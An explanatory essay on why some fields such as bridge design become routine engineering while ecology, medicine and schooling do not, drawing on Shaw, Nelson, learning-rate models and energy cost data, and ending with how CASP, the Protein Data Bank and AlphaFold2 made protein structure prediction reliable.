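# Why some fields become routine engineering and others do not, and where AI automation of research may stall

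## What makes a field routine engineering?

Routine engineering is work in which ordinary trained practitioners use codified methods to get a predictable result at a known failure rate. For example, an engineer designing a short highway bridge takes the loads and material strengths from published standards and calculates, before construction, how much weight the deck will carry. Despite decades of research by able people, much of ecology and clinical medicine does not work this way. An ecologist restoring a wetland, or a physician choosing a drug for a new patient, may have good reasons for a decision and still be unable to promise the outcome.

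The difference matters for research automation, in which AI does research tasks, from forming hypotheses to running and interpreting experiments, with little human work. Researchers can now do much of protein structure prediction, weather forecasting and chip design on a computer, but far less of ecology or medicine. How much AI will change this depends on what has held those fields back. If the obstacle is slow approval, faster analysis will save little time. If researchers have no easy way to find out which ideas work, more ideas will mostly add to the number waiting to be tested.

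### From craft to engineering

Mary Shaw, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, developed an account of engineering to ask whether software development deserved the name. Her lecture slides, *Progress toward an Engineering Discipline of Software*, define engineering as the creation of cost-effective solutions to practical problems by applying codified knowledge. Many definitions use "scientific" instead of "codified". Shaw's word also covers knowledge such as a table of timber strengths or a tested rule of thumb, which can guide a design even when no theory explains it.

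Design work ranges from routine to innovative. In *tl;dr*, Kang and Shaw (2024) describe routine design as solving familiar problems with a great deal of reuse of earlier work, and innovative design as looking for novel solutions to unfamiliar problems. Most real projects mix the two, and Kang and Shaw expected the innovative parts to resist automation most. A problem's place in this range can change. According to *An `AI in Design' View of Design*, routineness depends on the type, amount and organisation of the knowledge that the designing system holds, so a bridge that required innovative design in one century can be routine in another.

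Shaw described the path between the two ends in a 1990 article. A field starts as a craft and then enters a commercial stage. According to McConnell's summary in *Art, Science, and Engineering* (2001), organisations at this stage get respectable quality from carefully chosen, well-trained people who change familiar practices a little at a time. They run into some problems that trial and error cannot solve. If enough money is at stake, a science develops around those problems, and professional engineering begins once its theories improve commercial practice.

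Shaw's main example is bridges. Roman builders learned from failure and repair and did not deliberately use mathematics to determine a bridge's size or shape, yet their construction methods lasted until the nineteenth century. Builders in the Renaissance and the Industrial Revolution used rules of proportion to make longer, lighter spans, and then moved to iron. Theorists struggled most to find the right basic concepts, such as force. On Shaw's timeline, good theories of statics and of the strength of materials existed by about 1700, tables of material properties by 1750, formal analysis of a bridge structure by 1850, and a systematic theory only by 1950. Routine design therefore came long after the basic laws were known. Software moves faster, but a software technology still typically takes 15 to 20 years to be ready for popular use, according to a review by Redwine and Riddle that Shaw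 cites in a keynote on software architecture.

### Four tests of routineness

Shaw's account can be turned into the four tests below, which apply to any field. The first two come almost directly from Shaw, and the other two are implied by the comparison with bridges.

*Do practitioners predict the result before they act?* Shaw said in a 2015 talk, covered in InfoQ's *Software*, that engineers making a design decision want to know what properties the product will have. The prediction has to be specific enough to turn out wrong. A field fails this test if its experts explain every outcome convincingly afterwards but never commit to a prediction beforehand.

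*Do ordinary practitioners succeed?* According to Shaw's slides, engineering lets ordinary people do what once took virtuosos. Pennsylvania's transportation department went further and automated the design of simple bridges. In 1985 it hired a firm to write a program that would design and draft simple one-span bridges, 18 to 200 feet long, to the department's specifications. The Transportation Research Board reported that the department had designed more than 160 bridges with the program by June 1990. The department later made the program compulsory for simple bridges. The program needed no machine learning because engineers had already codified nearly everything it had to contain.

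*Does the method transfer to new settings?* Chemical engineering passed this test after Arthur Little, in 1915, broke the vast number of industrial processes down into a few "unit operations", such as distillation, filtration and heat transfer. Invention & Technology's *America's High-Tech Triumph* recounts that an engineer trained in these could combine them as a new product required. Transfer has limits even in mature fields. The Open University teaches that using old technology in an old context is routine design, while using it in a new context is innovation. The test for a field is therefore how different the new setting can be before the old method stops working.

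*Is the failure rate known and low?* The American Association of State Highway and Transportation Officials (AASHTO) publishes the main US bridge design code. AASHTO (2010) calibrated the code's basic strength requirement so that a single member, such as one girder, has a 2 in 10,000 probability of load exceeding strength during a 75-year design life, or about 2.7 in a million per year. The probability for the whole bridge is much lower because neighbouring girders take up part of the load as one softens, according to the bridge magazine Aspire (2008). How low the rate must be depends on the stakes. In the 2015 talk, Shaw said the need for engineering depends on how bad a failure would be and whether a person could step in before the harm was done.

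### Why the problem is the right unit

American bridges fail at a rate of roughly one in 4,700 a year, about eighty times the design figure for a single overloaded member. The code may still be right about girders, because its figure covers only overloading, and rivers also cause failures. Engineers Ireland's *Why do bridges fail* reports an analysis that attributed 53% of failures to hydraulic causes, which apparently include scour, the erosion of the bed beneath a bridge's foundations. Stanford University's *When bridges collapse* describes research suggesting that current assessments may underestimate how vulnerable existing bridges are. Within the same profession, then, sizing a girder for traffic passes all four tests, while judging whether an old pier will survive the next flood does much worse.

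Software is just as mixed. McConnell pointed out that programmers had written payroll systems, inventory systems and compilers so many times that these should need far less new design than they usually got. In 2015, Shaw looked at recent software failures in health care and other critical uses and concluded that the discipline as a whole was not yet routine engineering. The two judgements are compatible because McConnell's applies only to familiar kinds of program.

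A single verdict on "medicine" or "ecology" is therefore too coarse to explain anything, and it leads to unfair comparisons. Predicting the folded shape of a protein is one narrow, well-specified task, while medicine is a profession with thousands of tasks, some of them routine and reliable. Choosing to compare these two partly determines the answer.

### Prediction, design and control

When people talk about "solving" a field, they often mean one of three separate achievements. Predicting a system means saying what it will do. Designing an object means specifying something that will have the desired properties once built. Controlling a system means keeping it near a chosen state despite outside disturbances.

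People can have the ability to predict, control or design something without having the other two. Astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead but cannot change when they happen. Roman builders designed bridges that stood for centuries, though they had no theory to predict the stresses inside an arch and could not control the river underneath. People can control a room's temperature with a thermostat without forecasting the weather or knowing how to design a furnace.

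A thermostat works by feedback. It measures the temperature, compares it with the target and switches the heating on or off. Shaw lists this "closed loop control" among the standard ways of structuring software. Feedback reduces how much an engineer has to predict, since she can expect the room to stay near 20 degrees without predicting gusts of wind. But it requires timely measurements and a way to make large enough corrections. Feedback helps a forester very little if the result of a planting decision takes forty years to appear.

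The first test of routineness is therefore whether practitioners can predict the effects of their actions. Even a perfect forecast of what a system will do if left alone does not pass it. Similarly, a correct protein structure is useful in the search for a drug but is not enough to predict what the drug will do in a patient.

### Four candidate explanations

Chaos is one possible explanation for why some fields do not become routine engineering. In a chaotic system, tiny differences in the starting state grow until nobody can forecast the detailed future, even with the laws fully known. The time after which a forecast is no better than the long-run average is called the predictability horizon. Invention & Technology's *How Engineers Lose Touch* gives the example of all the car traffic in the United States, which people long believed to be fully predictable in principle "and thus controllable",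 until the study of chaos refuted them. It is doubtful, though, that predictability guarantees control or that control requires detailed predictability. Traffic lights, for example, keep a junction working without a forecast of every car. Evidence against chaos as the general explanation would include reliable results from a plainly chaotic system, or persistent unreliability in a system where small differences die away.

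Context-dependence is the extent to which the effect of the same action changes with the place, patient or population. It can make even careful engineering fail. The software on Lufthansa Flight 2904 took wheels turning above a certain speed as the sign that the aircraft was on the ground. Kang and Shaw report that when the flight landed on a wet runway in 1993, the wheels aquaplaned, the assumption failed, and the aircraft overran the runway, killing two people and injuring 56. Variety alone does not fully explain the difficulty, though. River crossings also differ, but Pennsylvania's program could design bridges for many of them because engineers knew which differences mattered and could enter them as numbers. A field whose cases vary widely but whose methods still transfer well would be evidence against this explanation.

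An institutional bottleneck is delay caused by rules, approvals, incentives, funding or organisations rather than by the problem itself. The computer scientist Frederick Brooks drew a similar distinction for software in *No Silver Bullet* (1987), separating essential difficulties, which are inherent in the software, from accidental ones, which only accompany its production at present. The two distinctions do not match exactly, because Brooks counted as essential the "arbitrary complexity" that human institutions force on a program, which redesigning the program alone cannot remove. A payroll system, for example, has to follow the tax code, however odd it is. An institutional explanation can still be tested. If someone lifts the rules or supplies the money and practitioners still cannot predict their results, institutions were not the main obstacle.

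The fourth candidate is a lack of cheap off-line tests with high predictive validity. An off-line test is a trial of a design away from its place of use, such as a simulation, a wind tunnel or an animal model. Its predictive validity is how closely its results match those in real use. Roman builders had almost no such tests, so they tested a design by building the bridge and learned of its flaws when the bridge failed. A modern engineer can use off-line tests to reject a hundred bad designs in an afternoon. The economist Richard Nelson built a theory of know-how around this difference. Engineers also have to learn which tests and calculations to trust. *The Experimental Assessment of Engineering Theory as a Tool for Design* (Vincenti, 2001) shows how research engineers used experiments to find out how well a theory would serve a designer.

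This explanation would be weaker if a field had cheap, valid off-line tests for decades and stayed unreliable, or if a field became routine without them. Roman building comes close to the second case. Builders who repeat similar structures for centuries, and can see when one fails, may reach dependable practice through full-scale trials alone, at least for structures like those they have built before. So a lack of off-line tests may better explain why a field progresses slowly than why it does not progress at all.

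The fourth explanation also risks being circular. A field with a test that tracks reality can, almost by definition, predict some of its results, so the explanation could be true of every case without explaining any. To avoid this, researchers have to measure the test's validity separately, against outcomes in real use, and check whether the good test came before the reliable practice or only along with it. The other three explanations may also act through this one. Chaos can limit what a simulation can forecast, an unmeasured difference between patients can make an animal model misleading, and a regulator can make a cheap trial expensive. Where that happens, the useful evidence is what changed first when a field improved.

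## What explanations have been given for uneven progress?

Technologies improve at very different speeds. Magee and co-authors divided technology into 1,757 domains and estimated how fast each improved, using patents issued between 1976 and 2015, according to ITIF (2020), a technology policy think tank. The slowest domain, mechanical skin treatment such as hair removal, improved by 1.9% a year, which doubles performance in about 37 years. The fastest, network management for client-server software, improved by 288.8% a year, or nearly fourfold. More than 60% of the domains improved by less than 12.5% a year, and the 20 fastest were all software.

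A field can be routine without improving quickly. Manufacturers make bicycles and fridges by routine methods, yet Our World in Data lists both among the many technologies whose prices do not fall steadily as production grows. Improvement and routineness are still related, because most fields become routine by improving their methods until ordinary practitioners can depend on them. Most explanations of uneven progress are about its speed, so they bear only indirectly on why some fields become routine.

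### Testing and feedback

Nelson (2002), in *On the Uneven Evolution of Human Know-How*, asked why societies have become so good at computing and at treating certain diseases, while schooling and business management seem to have improved little. Nelson uses heart surgery as an example of know-how. Some of the knowledge it requires is in textbooks, and some is tacit, meaning that surgeons can use it but cannot fully put it into words. The surgical team also relies on physical technologies, such as the apparatus that delivers the anaesthetic, and on what Nelson calls social technologies, which are ways of dividing and coordinating work. All complex activities mix these ingredients, but teaching consists mostly of tacit knowledge and social technologies.

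Nelson accepts that money explains some of the unevenness. Drug companies expect little profit from tropical diseases in poor countries, and governments have paid for little research on them. But many other needs remain unmet even though anyone who met them would earn a fortune. Nelson wrote that doctors could cure Hodgkin's lymphoma and testicular cancer but not breast or prostate cancer, and nobody doubts the demand for cures for the latter two. This comparison weakens the case for money as the explanation, because the same profession treats all four diseases and faces similar regulators. It doesn't rule money out, because Nelson gives no research budgets for the four diseases.

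Another possibility is that some fields have stronger science behind them. Nelson and a colleague found in 1997 that industries advance faster when they draw on stronger sciences, but this doesn't explain why some sciences are stronger. Nelson argues that strong science helps people run good experiments, but that being able to experiment on a technology also strengthens the science. The transistor, for instance, gave the new field of materials science problems to work on and gave sponsors a reason to fund it.

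According to Nelson, this loop runs quickly only when researchers can isolate the technology from most of its surroundings and their off-line tests reliably predict how it will perform in practice. This usually requires that the design tolerate the conditions that vary in practice, or that its users can shield it from them. Chemical engineers had such tests in pilot plants, and aircraft designers had them in wind tunnels. Researchers also need clear feedback soon after they make a change, and other people must be able to repeat the result in order to build on it. Trials in real use remain necessary, so progress goes back and forth between the laboratory and practice.

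Schooling meets almost none of these conditions. Researchers have repeatedly reported that a method worked in a laboratory school, then found the success hard to duplicate elsewhere. Nelson argues that nobody can describe a teaching method precisely enough to know whether a second teacher is using it. Its success may also depend on the other children in the room or on life at home, and the researchers may not know which mattered. Its lasting effects can take years to appear, and people disagree about which effects count. Nelson attributes these problems to the nature of teaching, not to the quality of education researchers, some of whom took the argument as an insult.

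Medicine, like education, deals with individuals who differ from one another, yet it has advanced much further. Nelson begins his explanation with two examples: people learned that limes prevent scurvy and that aspirin relieves headaches long before anyone could explain why. They could learn this because both remedies are well-defined substances. An instruction to swallow lime juice is hard to get badly wrong, so one ship's experience could guide another. Nelson compares this with a conclusion from a 1999 US National Research Council report on learning, that students arrive with preconceptions and may not grasp new ideas unless teachers engage with those preconceptions. That may well be true, but it is less specific as guidance for teachers than an instruction to hand out limes.

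Medicine loses its advantage where a treatment is not well defined. Nelson's examples are obesity, where doctors cannot separate a treatment's effect from the effects of everything else in a patient's life, and environmental causes of cancer, where researchers learn little from animal tests. Progress can also be slow when treatments are physical and fairly well specified, as with breast cancer. Nelson blames the slow progress there on decades of dispute over which treatments worked, with no evidence clear enough to settle it.

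One objection is that human behaviour is more complex than machinery. Nelson does not deny this but prefers to ask about experiments, because that leads to the question of whether anything can be changed. Manufacturing changed a great deal as managers broke factory work into explicit routines, machines took over many of them, and engineers could then experiment on the machines. Schools could change in the same way to some extent. Nelson points out that a modest number of standard shoe sizes fits most people, and teaching methods might turn out to be similar. But Nelson doubts that parents would accept the control over children's lives that a fully standardized system would require.

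Nelson called the essay a "very preliminary exploration", and its evidence is mostly cases. The scurvy case weakens the charge that the argument is circular, because sailors had a clear test and a working remedy well before they had a theory. The essay also allows for progress without strong science or off-line tests, provided that people can recognize, evaluate and copy variations in actual use, which fits the case of the Roman bridge builders. Nine years later, in *The Moon and the Ghetto revisited*, Nelson (2011) still used disease and schooling as the main contrast, and added global warming as a problem for which society badly needed new technology but had found it hard to get.

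### A standardized core

Daniel Sarewitz, a scholar of science policy, and Nelson turned this argument into advice for governments in a 2008 article in *Nature*. They compared vaccination with teaching children to read, two goals that nearly everyone supports and that researchers have studied at length. Hill, in *Three rules for technological fixes*, reproduces their rules for recognizing a problem that technology can fix. In plainer words:

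1. The technology itself must contain most of the cause and effect that leads from the problem to the solution.
2. People must be able to judge its effects by criteria that are fairly clear and uncontroversial.
3. Research is most likely to be decisive when it improves a standardized technical core that already exists.

A standardized core is a well-specified object or procedure that produces most of the effect wherever people use it. A vaccine is an example, because its protection depends little on the skill of the nurse or the organisation of the clinic. ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* quotes Sarewitz and Nelson as saying that vaccination succeeds in the United States despite a "notoriously dysfunctional health care system". The benefits of vaccines were clear enough for doctors, schools, insurers and regulators to coordinate around them, although some people have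 opposed them from the beginning. Reading instruction has no equivalent core. Sarewitz and Nelson found no method that had stayed dominant, and no compelling evidence that teaching had become more effective, even over a century.

Vaccination is evidence that poor institutions are not always the main obstacle, although diseases that still have no vaccine need a separate explanation. It also shows that a core can come before the science. People developed the first vaccine more than two centuries ago by trial, guided by folk wisdom, and researchers have improved on it since.

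The rules are better for sorting today's problems than for explaining how a field acquires its core, because the third rule requires a core to exist already. Sarewitz said governments should present research on problems that fail the rules as a search for basic knowledge and new approaches, with success possible only in the long term and a significant chance of failure.

### Known laws and unmeasured context

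Another explanation, drawn from physics, is that a field becomes dependable once scientists discover its laws. Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Science in the Age of Algorithms*, argue that this works only for what they call closed sciences, where a small set of fixed rules governs the outcomes and the difficulty lies in working out the consequences. Mathematics is their clearest example. Patchwork sciences, by contrast, have many partial theories, each useful in some settings, and no small set of laws at the scale where people work. They include economics and psychology, but also medicine, biology and chemistry.

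Chemistry is the surprising case because its basic law, the Schrödinger equation, has been known for a century. The equation describes how the electrons and nuclei in a molecule behave. Chemists want to know which compounds a reaction will produce, but the equation can't be solved exactly for most real mixtures. Computational chemists do estimate the outcomes of some reactions from approximations to it, so Mullainathan and Rambachan overstate when they write that no chemist uses the equation to predict reactions. But most chemists reason with local rules, such as those about how strongly an atom attracts electrons or whether a bulky group of atoms blocks the way. They learn from experience which rule matters most in a given reaction, and some chemists are better at this than others.

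Medicine works the same way. Doctors read an electrocardiogram as if the heart were an electrical dipole, with one positive and one negative pole, and ignore the signal's complicated path through the tissue. They treat sepsis with bundles of measures that worked in earlier patients rather than deriving the treatment from immunology.

Mullainathan and Rambachan give a formal reason why such fields keep many theories. Suppose that an outcome *y* depends on measured features *x* and unmeasured features *z*:

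y = g(x, z)

The law *g* is the same everywhere, but the mix of unmeasured features *z* differs from place to place. Someone who knows only *x* can at best forecast the average outcome over the local mix of *z*. For example, a drug might lower blood pressure by 10 points in people with an undiscovered gene variant and do nothing for anyone else. In a town where 80% of people carry the variant, the average fall is 8 points, and in a town where 20% carry it, the average is 2. A doctor who applied the first town's result to the second would expect four times the true average benefit.

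In this framework, a theory is a deliberately restricted set of formulas linking *x* to *y*. The restriction makes the theory less accurate where data are plentiful, but lets people fit it to a new setting with few observations. A false but simple theory can forecast better than the true one when important features are unmeasured. Economists therefore keep using theories they know to be partly wrong.

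This precise account of context-dependence also suggests a remedy. If someone finds the gene variant and develops a test for it, the unmeasured feature becomes measurable and the difference between the two towns is no longer puzzling. Mullainathan and Rambachan put Mendel's work on heredity in this category because its great contribution was to propose something new to measure. They expect algorithms to help with such discoveries, but they also say that variation between contexts is permanent because nobody can measure everything. These claims can both be true, in which case the important question about any field is how much the outcome depends on unmeasured features.

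A patchwork science can also support routine engineering. Chemical engineers routinely design distillation columns, and Nelson counts chemistry among the strong sciences. They do not need one theory that covers every reaction if they can use a pilot plant to learn how a particular process will behave. Mullainathan and Rambachan regard AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures, as a major breakthrough that has produced no new theory of how proteins fold.

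### Parts that interact

Designers face another difficulty when changing one part of a technology forces changes in others. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) models this mathematically. In the model, a technology consists of components, each with its own cost, and changing one component alters the costs of a cluster of *d* components, including itself. At each attempt, an innovator picks a component at random, draws new random costs for its whole cluster, and keeps the change only if the cluster's total cost falls.

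The simplest case is a single component whose cost *c* lies between 0 and 1, with new costs equally likely to fall anywhere in that range. The chance that a new draw beats the present cost is then *c*. When it does, the new cost is on average half the old one, which saves *c*/2. Multiplying the chance by the saving gives the average change per attempt:

dc/dt ≈ −c²/2

The solution falls in proportion to 1/*t*, where *t* is the number of attempts. (The exact average is 1/(1 + *t*), which is close to 1/*t* when *t* is large.) Progress slows because the better a design is, the fewer random changes would improve it.

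Now let the cluster contain *d* components. The innovator succeeds only if all *d* new costs add up to less than the old total, *C*. With two components, the successful combinations form a triangle inside a square of possibilities, and the triangle's area is proportional to C². With *d* components the chance of success is proportional to C^d. Once designers have halved the cost of a cluster of five, their next success is therefore 32 times less likely than before, while for a single component it is only half as likely. A success still saves an amount roughly proportional to *C*, so the average change is

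dC/dt ≈ −K × C^(d + 1)

where *K* is a constant. Solving this equation gives a cost that falls in proportion to t^(−1/d). McNerney and colleagues also include a number γ (gamma) for how hard it is to find cheaper versions of an individual component. Their full result is

cost ∝ t^(−1/(γd))

Improvement follows a power law whose exponent shrinks as more components interact but does not depend on the total number of components. A machine with a thousand independent parts eventually improves at the same proportional rate as one with ten.

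The table compares clusters of different sizes, with γ set to 1.

| Interacting components (d) | Fall in cost when attempts double | Attempts needed to halve the cost | Attempts needed to cut it to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2 times as many | 10 times as many |
| 3 | 21% | 8 times as many | 1,000 times as many |
| 5 | 13% | 32 times as many | 100,000 times as many |

For five components, the second column comes from 2^(−1/5), which is about 0.87. The row for three components is close to the fall of about 20% per doubling that studies of real industries often report.

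In real designs, some components have more connections than others, and one component can become a bottleneck. Designers can improve a component through any cluster that contains it, and the smallest such cluster offers the best chance of success. The component that is hardest to improve, even through its smallest cluster, sets the long-run pace for the whole technology. If there is only one bottleneck, costs stay flat for long periods and then drop suddenly. If several components are equally slow, their fluctuations average out and costs fall more smoothly.

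McNerney and colleagues acknowledge that real designers do not search at random, that γ is hard to measure, and that researchers usually have to use production figures as a stand-in for attempts. The model also assumes that the innovator always learns, immediately and without error, whether a change was an improvement. This assumption matters more for a comparison with Nelson, because teachers almost never get such feedback and doctors often do not.

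The two accounts can be combined. Nelson's conditions affect how many informative attempts a field can make in a year, and the exponent determines how much those attempts reduce cost. If better testing allowed ten times as many attempts, the cost would fall by 90% for a single component but by only about 37% for a cluster of five. So even a field with excellent tests may gain little from many more new ideas if its parts interact heavily.

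### Complexity and customization in energy technology

Energy researchers can examine these ideas using a large collection of cost records. They usually summarize a record as a learning rate, the percentage by which cost falls each time cumulative production or installed capacity doubles. *A review of methods to analyze technological change in industry* (Toribio-Ramirez, van der Zwaan and colleagues, 2025) warns that this is an observed pattern, not a law, and that cheaper materials or other changes may cause part of the fall. *Learning, economies of scale, and knowledge gap effects on power generation technology* (Pratama, Gidden and colleagues, 2025) explains power plant costs better by separating learning from economies of scale. There is some evidence that experience itself lowers prices. According to Our World in Data, weapons prices fell as production surged in the Second World War,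 when demand was driven by the war rather than by low prices.

Malhotra and Schmidt (2020), in *Accelerating Low-Carbon Innovation*, reviewed published learning rates and explained their differences by the technologies' design complexity and need for customization. Design complexity depends on how many components a technology has and how closely they interact. Need for customization is how much the design must change from site to site. The comparison covered 12 low-carbon technologies, according to IIT Delhi's *New study highlights the role of international coordination in promoting innovation* (2020). Malhotra and Schmidt divide each property into three levels and group the nine possible combinations into three types of technology.

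| Type | Place in the grid | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Simple and standardized | Solar modules, LED lamps |
| 2 | Moderately complex, moderately customized, or both | Wind turbines, rooftop solar systems |
| 3 | Highly complex, highly customized, or both | Nuclear plants, biomass plants with carbon capture, building retrofits |

Roberts interviewed the pair about the grid in *Which technologies get cheaper over time, and why?* Schmidt suggested judging a technology's complexity by how many other components have to change when an engineer replaces one. A phone takes a bigger battery of the same voltage without trouble, but longer blades on a wind turbine can bring the whole machine down. Schmidt put the learning rate of solar panels at about 20–25%. Many forecasts assume the same rate for direct air capture, which removes carbon dioxide from the atmosphere, but Schmidt objected that such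 plants will never be small, mass-produced objects like solar modules. He thinks the grid is too coarse to separate a rate of 12% from one of 15%, but can separate 10–12% from 20–25%. After ten doublings of cumulative production, a technology with a 10% learning rate costs 35% of its original price, while one with a 20% rate costs 11%.

Phenomenal World (2023) reports that nuclear construction costs rose as cumulative capacity grew in the United States, Japan and West Germany between the 1970s and the early 1990s. More recent programmes in India and South Korea held costs flat or cut them by 1–2% a year. The model of McNerney and colleagues cannot explain rising costs, because its innovator rejects every change that adds cost. Malhotra told Roberts that France and South Korea reduced costs somewhat through centralized, continuous programmes, and that differing national safety rules make it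 hard for countries to learn from one another.

According to IIT Delhi's summary, engineers find highly complex technologies extremely difficult to simulate or test in a laboratory (in Nelson's terms, to test off-line), so they have to learn from full-sized plants and may wait years for the next one. When technologies are highly customized, much of what engineers learned at one site becomes obsolete at another, which removes what Nelson calls replication.

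Solar panels also show a gap in the simple version of the theory. Schmidt said that most of the savings came from manufacturing rather than panel design. Producers learned to slice silicon thinner and waste less of it, and hundreds of production steps gave them hundreds of places to save money. A stone axe is simpler, but its makers have almost nothing left to improve. Yet in the model of McNerney and colleagues, an object with one component should improve fastest. The model allows the cost of every component to approach zero, which is reasonable for a transistor but plainly wrong for an axe.

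A technology's position on the grid can also change. Wind turbine makers began with many local designs and later settled on a standard platform, adding special blade coatings for deserts or cold climates. Developers of small modular reactors hope to do something similar for nuclear power. But Malhotra warned against setting standards too early, since a standard can shut out a better design.

The main weakness of the comparison is measurement. Malhotra and Schmidt acknowledge that researchers still need a systematic, replicable way to place technologies on the two scales. With only 12 cases, and with the cost records already known, the person classifying them could easily be biased towards the expected answer. Learning rates also change over time. Wang, Jakhmola and colleagues used the same three types in *The paradox of faster learning and slower cost reduction as technologies mature* and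 found that the rate rose in 35 of 49 records as a technology moved from its early phase into rapid growth.

Greene, Gidden and colleagues (2026), in *Drivers of technology diffusion speed in countries*, ran a much larger test, using 1,750 national records covering 112 technologies, from farming to digital devices. They measured how fast technologies spread, not how fast they became cheaper. Complex technologies spread more slowly than simple ones, and customized technologies more slowly than standardized ones, as Malhotra and Schmidt would expect. But technologies that were both complex and customized did not spread significantly more slowly than the two separate effects would predict. Technology traits explained more of the variation in speed than country traits did, and a country's research spending had no significant relationship with speed. Both results count somewhat against explanations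 based on money and institutions. Still, no combination of traits explained more than 32% of the variation.

### Where the predictions differ

On all of these accounts, progress should be faster where people can specify an object precisely and reuse it in many places without redesigning it, and effort alone is not enough. None of the accounts relies on chaos. They differ on what to change first in a stuck field.

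These explanations can support each other, but they would lead a funder to spend money on different things. Breast cancer, as Nelson described it in 2002, is a good example. On Nelson's account, doctors most needed trials that would settle which treatment worked. A researcher using Mullainathan and Rambachan's framework would look for unmeasured differences between patients or tumours, because a treatment that helps one group and not another will give confusing results even in a well-run trial. A researcher guided by the design-complexity model would look for treatments that act on one part of the disease without disturbing many others.

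Climate policy produced an open disagreement. Hill reports that Sarewitz and Nelson applied their rules in 2008 and favoured research on capturing carbon dioxide from the air over research on low-carbon energy sources. A machine that removes the gas acts directly on the problem wherever it stands. Malhotra and Schmidt's grid favours solar panels, and solar power has become very cheap. IIT Delhi cites an auction in Portugal in August 2020 at $0.01316 per kilowatt-hour, a record low. But the grid had the advantage of hindsight, and the two predictions concern different outcomes. A cheap solar panel reduces emissions only if grid operators, power companies and governments make use of it, and the first rule warns about this kind of dependence on other people's decisions.

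The explanations differ most sharply on schooling. Nelson considers teaching innately harder to improve than much of medicine because so much of it is tacit and social. Mullainathan and Rambachan agree that mathematics teaching has been a craft, but think this could change now that online platforms record every step and error of thousands of students. An algorithm trained on these records might learn which explanation clears up which confusion. The decisive test would be whether teachers in classrooms that supplied none of the data could use the algorithm to predict which explanation will help a particular child. If they could, then missing measurements were a large part of the problem. If the predictions held only on the platform, the result would resemble the laboratory-school successes that Nelson found so hard to repeat.

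## Why did protein structure prediction become reliable?

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids. Nearly all living things use the same 20 kinds. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines what the protein can do, such as which other molecules it can bind. The protein folding problem is to predict this shape from the order of the amino acids alone.

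Biologists can find the order of a protein's amino acids cheaply because DNA encodes it. The protein's shape is much harder to determine. In X-ray crystallography, the most common method, researchers grow crystals of the protein, fire X-rays at them and reconstruct the shape from the resulting pattern. A single structure can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more, according to the economists Hill and Stein (2026) in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*. Since the 1970s, researchers have solved about 130,000 unique protein structures, fewer than 0.1% of the proteins whose sequences they know.

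Calculating the shape from physics did not work well either. In 1969 the biophysicist Cyrus Levinthal estimated that a small protein of 100 amino acids has about 10^47 possible shapes. A chain that tried 10^13 of them every second would need more than 10^16 times the age of the universe to try them all. Proteins usually fold within minutes, so they don't search at random, but simulating how they fold takes an enormous amount of computing. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) add in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* that models of the physics were not accurate enough and that a protein's stability depends on its surroundings.

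The atoms of a folding protein move chaotically, but copies of the same protein usually settle into the same shape whatever route they take. Predicting the final shape therefore doesn't require predicting the route, so chaos was not the main obstacle.

### What researchers had by 2020

This stable final shape gave researchers a fixed target. Two laboratories that determine the same protein's structure under similar conditions should get nearly the same result. Nelson found this kind of replication missing in schooling.

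Researchers also had a large public collection of known structures, the Protein Data Bank, which dates from the early 1970s. Since the 1990s, scientists who determine a structure have had to deposit it there to publish a paper about it. This rule turned the work of thousands of laboratories into a single set of examples.

Cheap DNA sequencing supplied another kind of record. Related proteins in different species usually have similar shapes but somewhat different sequences, and the differences contain clues to the shape. Jumper and colleagues built a database of 2.2 billion protein sequences, sorted into 66 million families.

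Finally, the field had a trusted test. In 1994 computational biologists started CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, a contest held every two years. Experimenters hand over the sequences of proteins whose structures they have solved, or are about to solve, but have not made public. Teams submit predictions, and independent assessors compare them with the experimental structures. The main score for single proteins lays the predicted shape over the real one as closely as possible and counts how many amino acids are near the right place:

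score = (P1 + P2 + P4 + P8) / 4

Here P1 is the percentage of amino acids within 1 ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre) of their experimental positions, P2 the percentage within 2 ångströms, and so on. If the four percentages are 70, 85, 95 and 100, the score is 87.5. Assessors had long treated a score of 90 as equivalent to experimental accuracy.

Hill and Stein report that the winning teams' average score rarely exceeded 40 through 2016. Google DeepMind's first AlphaFold reached nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold2 reached nearly 90 in 2020. The field therefore had a valid, easily run test for 26 years before it had a reliable method. This is evidence that a good test is not enough. CASP let researchers recognize a better method when one appeared, but they still needed enough examples and sequences to build it. Developers could also have tested their methods on archived structures they had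 held back, but CASP had the advantage that nobody could tune a method to answers they had already seen.

### How AlphaFold2 uses related sequences

By around 2010, according to *Starting at Go*, researchers had begun turning to statistical clues as they realized that physics alone would not give them atomic accuracy. One such clue is that amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to change together across many species, even when they are far apart in the chain. Suppose the 12th and 80th amino acids touch, and one has a positive charge and the other a negative charge. A mutation that reverses the first charge makes the two repel each other, which may spoil the fold. A second mutation that reverses the other charge can repair it.

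AlphaFold2 uses the clues in these steps:

1. It searches databases for related sequences and lines them up in a table, with one row for each sequence and one column for each position in the chain.
2. It sets up a second table with an entry for every pair of positions, which describes how the two amino acids sit relative to each other.
3. It passes both tables through 48 blocks of calculation, each of which uses one table to correct the other. The corrections favour distances that can exist together in space. If A is 5 ångströms from B, and B is 5 from C, then A cannot be more than 10 from C.
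4. It treats the amino acids as loose pieces, and shifts and turns them until they form a shape that fits the tables. It then feeds the result back through the network to refine it.
5. It gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100.

The network learned to read the clues from examples, not from written rules. Jumper and colleagues trained it on structures that the Protein Data Bank had released by April 2018, adjusting it to reduce the error in its predictions. They then used it to predict the structures of about 350,000 proteins, kept the most confident predictions and trained a new network on a mixture of these and the experimental structures.

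In the 2020 contest, AlphaFold2's typical error in the position of the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best method had an error of 2.8 ångströms. AlphaFold2 was also accurate outside the contest, with a median error of 1.46 ångströms on 3,144 protein chains that were newer than the training data and had no close relative in it. But accuracy fell substantially when the program could find fewer than about 30 related sequences, and finding more than about 100 helped little. Jumper and colleagues suspect that the network needs the sequences to find the rough shape but can refine the details without them.

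General-purpose AI also seems to depend on these records. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026) tested whether coding agents could predict protein structures themselves. The agents did reasonably well with access to sequence and structure databases and much worse without it. They were also barely better than chance at choosing their best attempt.

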